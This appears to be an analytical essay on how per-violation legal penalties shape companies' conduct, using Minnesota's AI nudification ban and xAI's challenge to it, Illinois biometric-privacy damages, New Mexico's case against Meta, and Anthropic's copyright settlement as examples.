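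The ban exempts any tool that requires substantial use of the user's own technological or artistic skill and judgment. That presumably covers an ordinary photo editor but not a chatbot that undresses someone in a photo in response to one sentence. An AI editor is harder to classify if the user selects areas by hand, then adjusts and combines the results.

The statute has no exception for people who consent to the picture. A company can be liable regardless of what it knew or intended, and there is no safe harbour for a company that tried to prevent the image. The person depicted can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order if either party lives in Minnesota.

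Minnesota's civil penalty applies to each unlawful access, download or use, though people often call it a penalty per image. One use might produce several images. The courts would have to decide whether a person who downloads an app, opens it and nudifies one photograph accounts for one violation or three.

The $500,000 penalty is a maximum, so a judge can be lenient with a careful company. A court that found ten violations could order $500 for each, whereas a $500,000 minimum would require it to order at least $5 million, even against a company with excellent safeguards. But the statute doesn't require leniency, and a developer can't know in advance how lenient a judge will be.

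### xAI's complaint

xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Its other main objection concerns the liability rule. As Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, summarises the complaint, a platform's liability depends only on whether a user managed to create a covered image. The complaint puts the exposure for a hundred thousand images at $50 billion.

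No court is likely to order that much, but the number of images is plausible. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days after xAI launched a new editing feature, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate covers sexualised images in general, many of which might not meet Minnesota's definition. If one in a thousand met the definition and came from a user in Minnesota, the maximum penalty would be $1.5 billion.

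xAI says that its rules already forbid users to nudify real people and that it enforces them. According to figures from the complaint that the state quotes, in 2026 xAI had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and there had been 244 arrests. It has also sued users who it says evaded its filters. Its lawyers argue that strict liability discourages the very companies that prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition.

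In the complaint, xAI also said it would restrict image editing for users in Minnesota in response to the law, and would change nothing without it. It is less clear how much xAI meant to restrict, because one heading uses the word "withhold", which suggests removing the feature, while the text uses "restrict in various ways". MPR News reported that xAI had told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users.

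xAI gave this account of its own plans as a litigant. It needed to persuade a judge that the law would hurt it, so it had a reason to exaggerate what it would give up. But saying that it could easily restrict the feature also weakened its claim of serious harm, and the state soon used this point against it.

### What xAI changed between August and October

*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of what followed, relying on xAI's own statements. xAI said that it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added state-specific restrictions to Grok Imagine, its tool for making and editing pictures and videos. It also reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota increased by more than 10%, so it had evidently kept the tool running there.

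The difference between states is fairly good evidence that the law caused the changes. xAI had many other reasons to be careful, but they applied everywhere and don't explain why Grok would work differently in Minnesota than in Wisconsin. Five children had brought a class action over sexual images of them, two Arkansas families and a British member of parliament had also sued, and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims.

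In January, after a worldwide backlash over sexualised images of women and children, xAI had already said it would stop people using Grok to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing wherever that was illegal (Fortune, 2026). xAI therefore seems to have had a policy of following local bans, and some means of applying it, before Minnesota passed its law. This makes it harder to credit the size of Minnesota's penalty for the later restriction, since a plain ban with a penalty of $5,000 might have produced the same result.

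Minnesota has less than 2% of the American population, so xAI gave up few users by restricting a feature there, while the maximum penalty per violation was the same as it would be in a much larger state. A developer would lose far more business by restricting the same feature in California or nationwide, so it might prefer to spend heavily on better filters.

In economic terms, xAI took more care by moderating more prompts, and slightly reduced its activity by disabling a capability in one state without leaving that state entirely. The hypothetical image developer had a similar option, refusing to edit photographs of real people, and took it at penalties far below $500,000. xAI appears to have behaved much as that model predicts for a developer that can cheaply separate out the dangerous uses.

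Nobody has published a count of harmful images from Minnesota before and after 1 August, so how much the changes helped is unknown. The moderation figure is a poor substitute. If xAI used to block 50 of every 1,000 editing prompts, a 10% increase would raise that to 55, and some of the extra five might be requests to edit harmless holiday photographs. Users could also get round location-based restrictions by disguising their location.

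xAI's rules already banned nudifying real people, so it is also odd that xAI had a capability to disable. Either its safeguards had been letting some of these images through, or the law covered edits that xAI considered acceptable, such as a realistic picture of a shirtless politician. Both could be true. The law made xAI deal with a failure of its safeguards in the first case, and remove something its users might legitimately want in the second.

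### Why Minnesota targets the tool

In February 2026, three women told a House committee considering the bill that a man they knew and trusted had nudified their photographs. One said he had made images of over 80 other women. Another worried that a 12-year-old could now make a fake nude of a classmate while walking between lessons. RAINN, an organisation that works against sexual violence, told the committee that more than 24 million people had used nudification apps in a single month. The legislature passed the bill by 197 votes to 1.

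xAI argues that Minnesota should rely on its earlier deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. The state replies that these laws don't prevent the images from being made and work only after someone has found one. It adds that a prosecutor also needs an offender who can be identified and brought before a Minnesota court. More than half of victims don't know who made the picture.

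Economic theory gives this argument considerable support. When most users escape detection, or couldn't pay if caught, penalizing them deters little. A company such as xAI is easy to find, can pay large sums, and can change the tool for everyone at once. The state cites the Supreme Court's 2005 *Grokster* decision on file-sharing software, which accepted that copyright owners may have no practical way to pursue every infringer and may have to pursue the distributor instead. This is a good reason to make the company liable for something, but it doesn't establish that the penalty should apply without fault or that the maximum should be $500,000.

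The state also argues that the harm begins when the software creates the picture, because creating it violates the victim's privacy and dignity even if nobody else sees it. The law therefore counts uses of the tool instead of publications, so a company can owe a penalty for a picture that a user made and immediately deleted.

The state's lawyers described the harm to xAI as purely financial and apparently minor, because xAI could adjust its tool. xAI had supported its request with one sworn statement and a copy of its policy, and neither document quantified the loss. The state also cited the sworn statement, which said xAI could selectively disable the editing feature, to argue that the law was narrow.

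The state also used xAI's enforcement record against it, arguing that the 70,000 reports showed that existing laws had failed and that xAI knew how to identify illegal uses but hadn't stopped them. This argument has some force, but a developer that never searched for illegal images would have had no such figures to quote. Under a penalty for each use, a company's own reports could also help the attorney general count violations. This is a real example of the theoretical problem with a penalty that is as high for the images a company reports as for those it hides.

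### The courts

The court has not yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional. xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect, and the district judge, Donovan Frank, refused it on 31 July. In *Order*, Frank (2026) reasoned that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the law suggested that the harm wasn't immediate. He had also told the two sides to try to agree to keep things as they were until a full hearing, but they couldn't.

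The day before that hearing, on 18 August, the US Justice Department pointed out that Minnesota's statute goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

On 4 September Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement for the rest of the lawsuit. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the finding that the public interest and the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State". Frank again relied on the delay. xAI had warned of the $500,000 penalties and of losing money and users, but Frank found that it hadn't shown these losses were likely to happen soon. xAI had already modified its tools in the state, which made an emergency harder to show. According to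 AI Challenge Watch, Frank didn't discuss which side was likely to win the lawsuit.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays a report that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. News reports describe it as pausing the law as a whole, although xAI had asked Frank only to stop enforcement against xAI itself.

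The one-sentence order is difficult to interpret. In February, the same appeals court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a different law, a ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a state legislator in that case had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, and the court held that the wait undercut any claim of urgency. xAI waited less than three months, and in its appeal it disputed that this was a delay at all. The judges may have agreed, or they may have thought xAI's free-speech claim was strong.

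On free speech, Minnesota argues that Grok Imagine is a tool, that providing a tool isn't speech, and that any speech is the users'. xAI replies that the law bans pictures because of what they show, which would normally require the state to prove it had no less restrictive way to reach its goal. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) compared the case with one over a California law on election deepfakes, much of which a court blocked. The guest thought Minnesota's case was probably stronger than California's because intimate images have less protection than political speech.

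If Minnesota loses because its definition covers too much speech, other legislatures will learn little about whether they can impose a penalty for each use. They could still try the same penalty with a different definition.

The injunction could also provide a second test of the penalty's effect. If xAI restored the old version of Grok in Minnesota once the threat of enforcement had gone, this would strengthen the evidence that the law had caused the restrictions. If xAI kept them, one reason might be that it feared penalties for the same images if the state eventually won. Another might be that the restrictions cost it very little.

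### Whether a safe harbour would have changed the response

xAI's complaint that the law has no safe harbour deserves to be taken seriously, because no filter is perfect. Suppose that users in Minnesota edit a million photographs of people each month and that xAI's safeguards fail once in every 100,000 edits. That would be ten unlawful images a month, and the maximum penalties would come to $60 million a year. xAI could make its filter ten times better and still face $6 million. If it switches off the relevant kind of editing altogether, its exposure falls much closer to zero. Strict liability with a very high maximum therefore favours restriction over better filters, unless the developer trusts the courts to order small penalties for rare mistakes.

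A safe harbour would reduce this pressure, but its effect would depend on what it required. It might protect any company that banned nudification in its terms of service, used filters, suspended offenders and reported images of children. xAI says it was already doing all of this, so it could have claimed the protection on 1 August without changing anything, and Minnesota would have got the same Grok as everyone else. That might be a reasonable outcome if the existing safeguards worked well. The estimate of three million sexualised images suggests that they once worked very badly, though it predates some of xAI's restrictions.

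A better safe harbour would depend on how well the safeguards performed. The state could require an independent tester to try a large set of nudification requests, including the tricks users share for evading filters, and protect a developer whose tool refused nearly all of them, provided it also fixed new failures within a few days. This would have given xAI a reason to improve its filter instead of disabling a feature, which would probably have helped users in other states too. It would also have protected a company from penalties for failures it found and reported. But someone would have to keep the test up to date, and a developer that passed it would have little reason to do better.

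Minnesota's lawyers defended strict liability, arguing that xAI knew about the illegal uses and couldn't deliberately ignore them. They could have argued instead that a company doesn't "allow" a user to nudify a picture if it makes a serious effort to stop the user, which would have brought the law closer to negligence. A court might still adopt that milder reading, but xAI could hardly have relied on that in August.

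A safe harbour protects a company when its filter makes a mistake, whereas a narrower definition would have reduced what the company has to block. xAI objects that the law covers pictures with no nudity and pictures with political, artistic, medical or educational value. The state's answers aren't entirely consistent. Its lawyers say that the requirement of realism exempts all parody and satire, but they also say that a satirical picture of a shirtless politician is fine as long as nobody makes it with an automatic tool, and they suggest Photoshop. Faced with both answers, a developer would probably block the picture.

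If the statute had covered only exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and sexual acts, it would have been closer to what xAI says it already prohibits. xAI could have allowed images of people in swimwear and of shirtless politicians. It would still have faced strict liability for every nude image that got through, so it would probably have kept its core restrictions. A narrower definition would therefore mainly have preserved harmless edits, provided that xAI could reliably distinguish them from prohibited ones.

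The main difficulty with adding an exception for consent is that Grok has no reliable way to check whether the person in an uploaded photograph has agreed. xAI would still block these requests if it remained strictly liable when users lied about consent. Letting it rely on the user's word would allow anyone to get a fake nude by ticking a box. RAINN's material for the legislature cites a study in which fewer than half of the nudification apps asked about consent. An exception still seems the most obvious improvement, since an adult who wants a fake nude picture of themselves harms nobody, though the state replies that such a person can take a real one.

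These changes would matter much less to a service that exists only to digitally undress people in images. It has no harmless business to protect and couldn't pass a serious safety test, so even a moderate penalty could close it, if Minnesota could enforce the penalty against its operator.

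## Counting violations: face scans in Illinois and teenage users in New Mexico

Minnesota's courts have not yet had to decide what counts as one use of a nudification tool. Courts in Illinois spent years on a similar question about fingerprints. The answer determined whether one restaurant chain faced tens of millions of dollars in damages or more than $17 billion for the same conduct, with the same damages per violation.

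Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), a company that wants to collect someone's fingerprint or face scan must first tell them in writing, explain why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a signed release. It also needs consent to pass the data to anyone else. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* sets damages of $1,000 per violation if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted deliberately or recklessly, or the person's actual loss if that is higher. People whose data the company took can sue, and since a 2019 ruling against the amusement-park company Six Flags, they have not had to show that they lost anything.

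### One employee's fingerprint

Latrina Cothron worked for the burger chain White Castle, which required employees to scan a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and work computers. An outside vendor checked each scan. According to Cothron's complaint, White Castle didn't ask for her consent until 2018, ten years after the law took effect. She sued on behalf of as many as 9,500 current and former employees.

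In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), four of the seven Illinois Supreme Court justices held that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission to the vendor. White Castle had argued that a company can collect a fingerprint only once, because after that the company already has it. The majority replied that the system has to capture the print each time to compare it with the stored copy.

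The dissenting justices worked out what this could mean for a single employee. If she works 250 days a year and scans her finger once a day for the computer and once a week for the pay stub, she makes 300 scans a year, or 1,500 over the five years for which she can sue.

| What the court counts | If White Castle was negligent | If it was reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Each scan | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
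| Each scan and each transmission | $3 million | $15 million |
| One collection per person | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| One collection and one disclosure per person | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Damages are five times higher for recklessness than for negligence, but counting each scan instead of each person multiplies them by 1,500. White Castle estimated damages of more than $17 billion for the whole class, or about $1.8 million per employee. Counting each employee once at $1,000 gives a total of $9.5 million.

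The majority had a serious reason for its reading, apart from the wording of the statute. If only each person's first scan counts, a company that has already broken the law has little reason to start complying, because later scans add nothing to what it owes. Any cap has this problem once a company reaches it. The problem is less severe than it sounds, because a restaurant keeps hiring people and each new employee adds a violation even under the per-person count. The employees can also ask a court to order the company to stop.

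The dissenters thought that an employee loses control of her fingerprint only once, at the first scan, just as you can disclose your middle name to someone only once, however often you repeat it. They also pointed out that a company that deliberately sold a fingerprint to a stranger would owe $5,000, while one that used it for routine logins could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much, even though selling it does more harm. An employee who understood the rule would also wait as long as possible before suing, because each day at work would add to her claim.

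Economic theory mostly supports the dissenters. A penalty far above the harm can make sense if most violations go undetected, but an employee who puts her finger on a scanner every morning knows she is being scanned. To justify multiplying $1,000 by 1,500, a legislature would have to believe that only about one such violation in 1,500 leads to a payment. To discourage companies from continuing old violations, the law could charge per person per year. Five years of unlawfully scanning one employee would then cost $5,000 at the lower rate.

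The majority softened its ruling by leaving damages to trial judges' discretion, which made the penalty harder to predict. It pointed to the statute's wording, under which a winning plaintiff "may" recover damages, and found nothing in the statute to suggest that the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. It also invited the legislature to clarify how damages should work. After the decision, a company could expect to face a claim for each scan, with a judge probably reducing the total by some unknown amount.

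In October 2022, in the first BIPA case to reach a jury, jurors found that the railway BNSF had violated the law 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class. The judge set damages at $5,000 per violation, or $228 million. The drivers' lawyers argued that the evidence showed 136,800 violations, which would have tripled the damages to $684 million. *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023) reports that the judge threw out the $228 million award after the White Castle ruling because damages were discretionary. BNSF later settled for $75 million.

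### One recovery per person

The legislature amended the law, as the court had invited it to do. Since August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person by the same method has committed one violation, and that person can recover only once. The same applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The legislature did not change the $1,000 and $5,000 amounts or the duties to give notice and get consent.

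The legislature didn't specify whether the change covered lawsuits already filed. Lawyers rushed to file more in the months between the vote and the governor's signature, according to Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026). Three federal trial judges then held that the older, larger damages still applied to older cases.

On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed all three. One of the plaintiffs was Reginald Clay, a truck driver who said that the railway Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times. The ruling cut his maximum statutory damages from $7.5 million to $5,000, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick explain in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, and Illinois law generally lets courts apply such a change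 to pending cases. Union Pacific still has to defend itself against a class action by potentially thousands of drivers, which went ahead in the autumn (Bilyk, 2026, *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*).

The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, note that the state's own courts could disagree. They add that the amendment doesn't expressly limit damages for some other violations, such as profiting from biometric data or failing to protect it. A company that collects data by two methods or sends it to two recipients might also owe more than one recovery.

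Counting violations per person can still produce a large total when a product has millions of users. Apple's Photos app groups pictures by the faces in them, and a class action alleges that the company collected face data from as many as 6.5 million people in Illinois without consent. At $1,000 to $5,000 each, the damages could total $6.5 billion to $32.5 billion. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the Seventh Circuit refused in July to hear Apple's appeal against the decision to let them sue as a class. The amendment solved the problem for an employer with a few thousand workers who clock in every day, but it does much less for a company whose product scans millions of people, and most large AI developers are in that position.

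### How companies responded

Complying with BIPA is cheap for an employer. Suppose it costs $5 per employee to hand out a notice and collect a signature. If damages are $1,000 per person, the signature is worth getting when the employer sees more than a 0.5% chance of having to pay. If damages are $1.5 million, that threshold falls to one in 300,000. An employer that knows about the law would probably get the signature in either case.

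White Castle nevertheless seems to have gone ten years without asking for consent. Perhaps it didn't realise that the law applied to its scanners, or thought that nobody would sue. Counting more violations doesn't deter a company that hasn't heard of the rule, although news of a $17 billion claim must have alerted many employers to BIPA.

Duffy and colleagues' advice to employers gives a fair idea of what care means under this law. They recommend listing every system that collects biometric data, keeping the signed releases, checking that vendors and backup systems actually delete old data, and considering whether to offer an alternative to the scanner. They also suggest dropping a biometric process if it isn't worth the trouble of complying. An employer would lose little by dropping the scanner from a time clock, because a badge or a PIN would do nearly the same job. But this is advice from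 lawyers, and it doesn't show how many employers followed it.

Some companies paid and then changed their products. Facebook agreed to a $650 million settlement over software that suggested whom to tag in photographs, and in November 2021 it announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. BIPA, the Illinois law, was at most one of several reasons for the shutdown. Facebook cited public concern about the technology and unclear rules from regulators, and the shutdown applied worldwide.

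Other companies withheld products or features from Illinois. Sony declined to sell its robot dog, Aibo, there, explaining that the dog analyses faces to behave differently around people it knows. In 2022 Meta switched off avatars and some camera filters in Illinois and Texas. It said the features didn't recognise anyone and weren't covered by either state's law, but that it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. Texas had sued Meta that year under its own biometric law, so Meta's decision can't be attributed to the Illinois law alone.

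The withdrawn products, unlike the time clocks, could scan people whose consent the company had no practical way to get. An employer can ask every employee for a signature before the first scan, but a company can't get a signed release from each guest who walks into a robot dog owner's living room, or from everybody in the background of a holiday picture uploaded to a photo app. Employers could therefore remove their liability completely at little cost and keep using the clocks. The other companies couldn't remove theirs however careful they were, so damages for each scan or each person gave them a reason to leave. A generative AI model is closer to the robot dog, because no filter catches every harmful output.

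Not every withdrawal is a loss to the public. Clearview AI built a face-search engine from photographs copied from the internet, without asking the people in them. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to stop selling access to the database in Illinois for five years. Many of the people in the photographs would say that a privacy law is meant to do this. In a separate class action, Clearview didn't have the cash for a large settlement, so it offered the class a share of the company, which meant that the victims would have gained if its business prospered. The Seventh Circuit undid that settlement in July 2026 because the nationwide class and the state groups lacked separate representatives, according to *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026).

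Companies also had an option between asking for consent and leaving, which was to keep face data on the user's own device. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) describes how companies have explored designs for years that both create and store the data there. Samsung's Gallery app sorts photographs by face in this way. In *G.T. v. Samsung*, the Seventh Circuit held that supplying the app didn't mean Samsung collected or possessed the data, because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that Samsung controlled it.

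This design protects privacy to some extent. A company that never receives the face data can't sell it, and a hacker can't steal it from the company's servers. But the people in the photographs still haven't consented to anything, and nobody owes them damages. The rule also rewards a company for giving up control, whatever the product then does. That seems harmless for a photo album, but less so if the same principle protected a developer that moved a dangerous model onto its users' computers. Minnesota's nudification law takes the opposite approach and penalises the company that supplies the tool.

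The same point could decide Apple's case. The plaintiffs say that since 2017 Apple has synchronised face data through iCloud and stored it on its own servers. Apple says it can't access this data. If Apple loses, other companies will have a strong reason to keep such data off their servers.

No study appears to separate the privacy BIPA protected from the services it discouraged. Illinois would be a good place to try, because the 2023 ruling and the 2024 amendment changed how violations are counted but not the damages per violation or the duties the law imposes. A researcher could compare employers' consent practices in Illinois and neighboring Indiana before and after each change, and count the features that companies withheld. The number of lawsuits would be a poor substitute. The dissenters in White Castle cited a report that BIPA cases rose by 65% in the two months after the ruling, but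 a rise in lawsuits could reflect larger damages and is weak evidence of whether employers were behaving better or worse.

### Meta's users in New Mexico

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its apps. The jury set penalties of $5,000 per user on each of two counts for 37,500 users, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for about $2 billion, based on 207,800 users. Both totals use the same penalty per user, so the difference of about $1.7 billion comes entirely from the number of users.

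If each day that one of the 37,500 users opened an app had counted as a separate violation, a year of daily use by all of them would have led to $68 billion in penalties on one count alone. The choice of what to count as a violation will matter again if any of the state lawsuits against OpenAI reaches the penalty stage.

The method of counting also affects what a company can do to reduce the penalty. Making a platform safer reduces the count if a court includes only users whom the platform harmed or misled. But if the court counts every young user in the state, making the app safer for them doesn't lower the count, and the surest way to reduce the penalty is to have fewer young users. Some parents would welcome that, but it is a change in the company's activity level and doesn't make the app safer for the teenagers who remain.

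A judge, Bryan Biedscheid, decided the second phase of the case, and on 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The money is for treatment and prevention programmes, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026), although news reports called it a fine. Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the harm to children to their pollution. A polluter's cleanup bill depends on how much pollution there is, so this kind of payment avoids the argument about what to count, though somebody still has to estimate what the programmes should cost.

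The two sums total $942 million, or roughly $450 per resident of New Mexico. Meta couldn't reduce them by leaving the state now, because they are for past conduct. Their effect on its future behaviour depends on whether it expects to owe similar sums in New Mexico or a much larger state.

The judge also ordered product changes, which a penalty alone would have left to Meta. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, warnings, hidden "like" counts and better methods of estimating age. The order covers only children in New Mexico. Meta could probably identify most of them from their internet addresses, but a federal privacy law limits what it can ask of children under 13 when checking their age.

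Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, although critics consider these among the most harmful features. He reasoned that Meta's competitors use them too, so restricting only Meta would damage its business. A penalty that applied to every platform wouldn't have this problem. The order also sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal. So far, the case offers much better evidence of how a court can arrive at a very large sum than of how such a sum affects a product.

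### Constitutional limits on the total

A company that thinks a total is absurd can ask a court to reduce it on constitutional grounds. For damages between private parties, the main limit is due process. The Supreme Court set the test in 1919, in a case about a railway that had overcharged passengers by 66 cents. The Court asked whether the penalty was "so severe and oppressive as to be wholly disproportioned to the offense", and upheld a penalty of $75, more than a hundred times the overcharge. That penalty concerned a single passenger's claim, and the test is much harder to apply when a class action adds up a million claims.

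ViSalus, the marketing company that owed about $925 million for its automated calls, raised this problem on appeal. It accepted that $500 per call was constitutional but argued that the total wasn't. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that a total can violate due process even if each part is lawful. It cancelled the award and told the trial judge to decide whether $925 million was too much. The Congressional Research Service notes that other appeals courts have suggested looking only at the amount per violation. The same company could therefore owe very different amounts depending on where people sued it.

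The violation was also fairly technical. ViSalus had collected its customers' phone numbers on enrolment forms, but the forms lacked a written disclosure that a 2013 rule required. Midpage's *Lori Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc* reports that the regulator gave ViSalus a retroactive waiver two months after the court awarded damages. ViSalus had asked for the waiver during the case but had not formally raised consent as a defence, so the waiver did not free the company from liability.

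The trial judge then declined to answer the Ninth Circuit's question. Klotz (2024) explains in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that the judge decided in February 2024 to see how many people claimed their money before considering the constitutional issue. If 15% or fewer did, ViSalus would owe at most about $139 million, and the court might let it keep the rest. Klotz complains that the judge never explained why $139 million would be acceptable. The complaint is fair, because the share of people who fill in a claim form has nothing to do with how much harm the calls did or how careless ViSalus was.

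Later cases have not produced a formula either. The Ninth Circuit asks whether the total is "gravely disproportionate" to the violation. In *Montera*, the trial court had awarded $8.3 million and the plaintiffs wanted $91 million. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back without saying whether either figure was reasonable (Inside Class Actions, *Ninth Circuit Gives Plaintiffs Second Chance at $91 Million in Statutory Damages*, 2024).

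Klotz would like courts to draw on the Supreme Court's decisions on punitive damages, in which the Court compares the award with the harm, the blameworthiness of the conduct and the penalties in similar cases. The Court has suggested that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation may be close to the limit. But statutory damages exist largely because some harms, such as that of an unwanted phone call, are hard to value in money, so courts may have no proven figure to compare the damages with.

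Penalties paid to a state are subject to a different limit, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Supreme Court's test is whether a fine is grossly disproportional to the gravity of the offence. The Court has held that the ban doesn't apply to punitive damages in lawsuits between private parties, so it couldn't help White Castle or ViSalus. Meta could invoke it against New Mexico's $375 million penalty, and xAI could do so if Minnesota ever sought billions for images made with Grok. A judge applying the test would presumably consider whether the company had tried to prevent the violations, so fault would matter somewhat even under strict liability, but the company wouldn't learn how much its efforts counted until after it had lost the case.

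### Does an unpredictable count deter more?

Uncertainty about the count doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence. The hypothetical image developer from earlier faces a penalty of $20,000 for each harmful image and spends $4.6 million on care. If a court were instead equally likely to charge it $5,000 or $35,000 per image, the average would still be $20,000, so a developer that cares only about average profit would spend the same amount. A more cautious developer might spend more to avoid the worst outcome, or might drop the feature.

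The result changes if the court counts something that spending on safety doesn't affect. Suppose the developer owes $100,000 for every day its feature can make a harmful image. No filter is perfect, so the developer owes $36.5 million a year however much it spends on safety. Spending more wouldn't reduce the penalty, so it spends the $1 million minimum. Its feature makes 1,000 harmful images, and it keeps a profit of $12.5 million. At $150,000 a day it would withdraw the feature, but no daily amount would lead it to improve the filter.

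Penalties with uncertain totals, like rare but enormous ones, deter less when the largest possible total is more than the company owns. Insurance might help, but lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *White Castle Ruling Shakes Up Biometric Litigation, Insurance* thought insurers might respond to per-scan claims by tightening their terms, which would leave some employers without cover.

A constitutional limit has a similar effect. If ViSalus had known that no court would make it pay more than $139 million, its calls after roughly the first 278,000 would not have increased what it expected to owe. It couldn't have known this, and that uncertainty preserves some deterrence. But it also pressures defendants to settle weak claims, because few managers would risk the company on a judge's view of what amount is proportionate.

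Settlements suggest that the largest totals are partly a bargaining tool. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, less than a thousandth of its $17 billion estimate and close to the $9.5 million it had calculated for a single $1,000 violation per employee. The legislature was changing the law at around the same time, which probably reduced the settlement, so the amount can't show what the per-scan rule would have cost had it survived. But a company that had read only the $17 billion figure would have badly overestimated what White Castle ended up paying, and might have given up a useful product as a result.

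## Copyright damages per work and the training of AI models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books. This was about a fiftieth of the maximum damages, a much smaller discount than White Castle got. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), copyright owners have brought dozens of cases against technology companies over the training of language models. *Bartz* was the first major American one to settle.

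### How the total grows

Under American copyright law, the owner of a work registered in time can claim statutory damages, normally $750 to $30,000 per work. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had good reason to believe it was doing nothing wrong. Infringement requires no fault, so the infringer's state of mind affects only how much it owes. The statute sets no cap on the total.

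Copyright law counts one violation per work, however many copies the infringer makes. This matters for AI because training copies the same text many times. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) lists five pirated copies of one novel, Andrea Bartz's *The Herd*, in Anthropic's files, and Anthropic admitted that it couldn't practically estimate how many times it had copied each book it used in training. A book's pirated and training copies together count as one violation. Illinois adopted much the same rule for fingerprints when it limited each person to one recovery.

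The total can still be very large, because training a language model requires many different texts. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. If each had been a separate eligible work, the $750 minimum would have come to $5.25 billion and the $150,000 maximum to over $1 trillion. PPC Land reports that Anthropic had raised $15 billion by then and expected to lose money in 2025 on revenue of at most $5 billion.

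### Training on books and keeping pirated ones

Anthropic got most of its pirated books from two online collections, Library Genesis in 2021 and the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. It could have bought the books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog". Three authors sued in August 2024.

In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, held that training a model on the three authors' books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's permission. He considered the use highly transformative, and nobody alleged that Claude had given users copies of the books. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic then destroyed. But he ruled separately on the permanent library of pirated books and refused to excuse it. He added that buying a copy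 later wouldn't cancel the liability for pirating it, though it might affect the damages.

The next month Alsup allowed the copyright owners of books in the two collections to sue as a class. The class covered only pirated copies of books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered with the Copyright Office in time. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced the seven million copies to 482,460 works.

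The registration rule therefore limits the total somewhat as a cap would, but arbitrarily, since an author's claim can depend on whether a publisher filed a form. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes an author who lost the payment on three books because the publisher hadn't registered them. The same publisher will receive half the payment for the two it did register.

### The settlement

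On 25 August 2025, about three months before the trial was due to start, the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 per listed work. The table compares this with what a court could have ordered for the same works.

| Basis | Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
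| Settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), the ordinary minimum is the most common award in copyright cases, and the settlement pays about four times that amount per work. The payment is 2% of the maximum. Even without finding that Anthropic had acted wilfully, a jury could have awarded damages nearly equal to all the money the company had ever raised.

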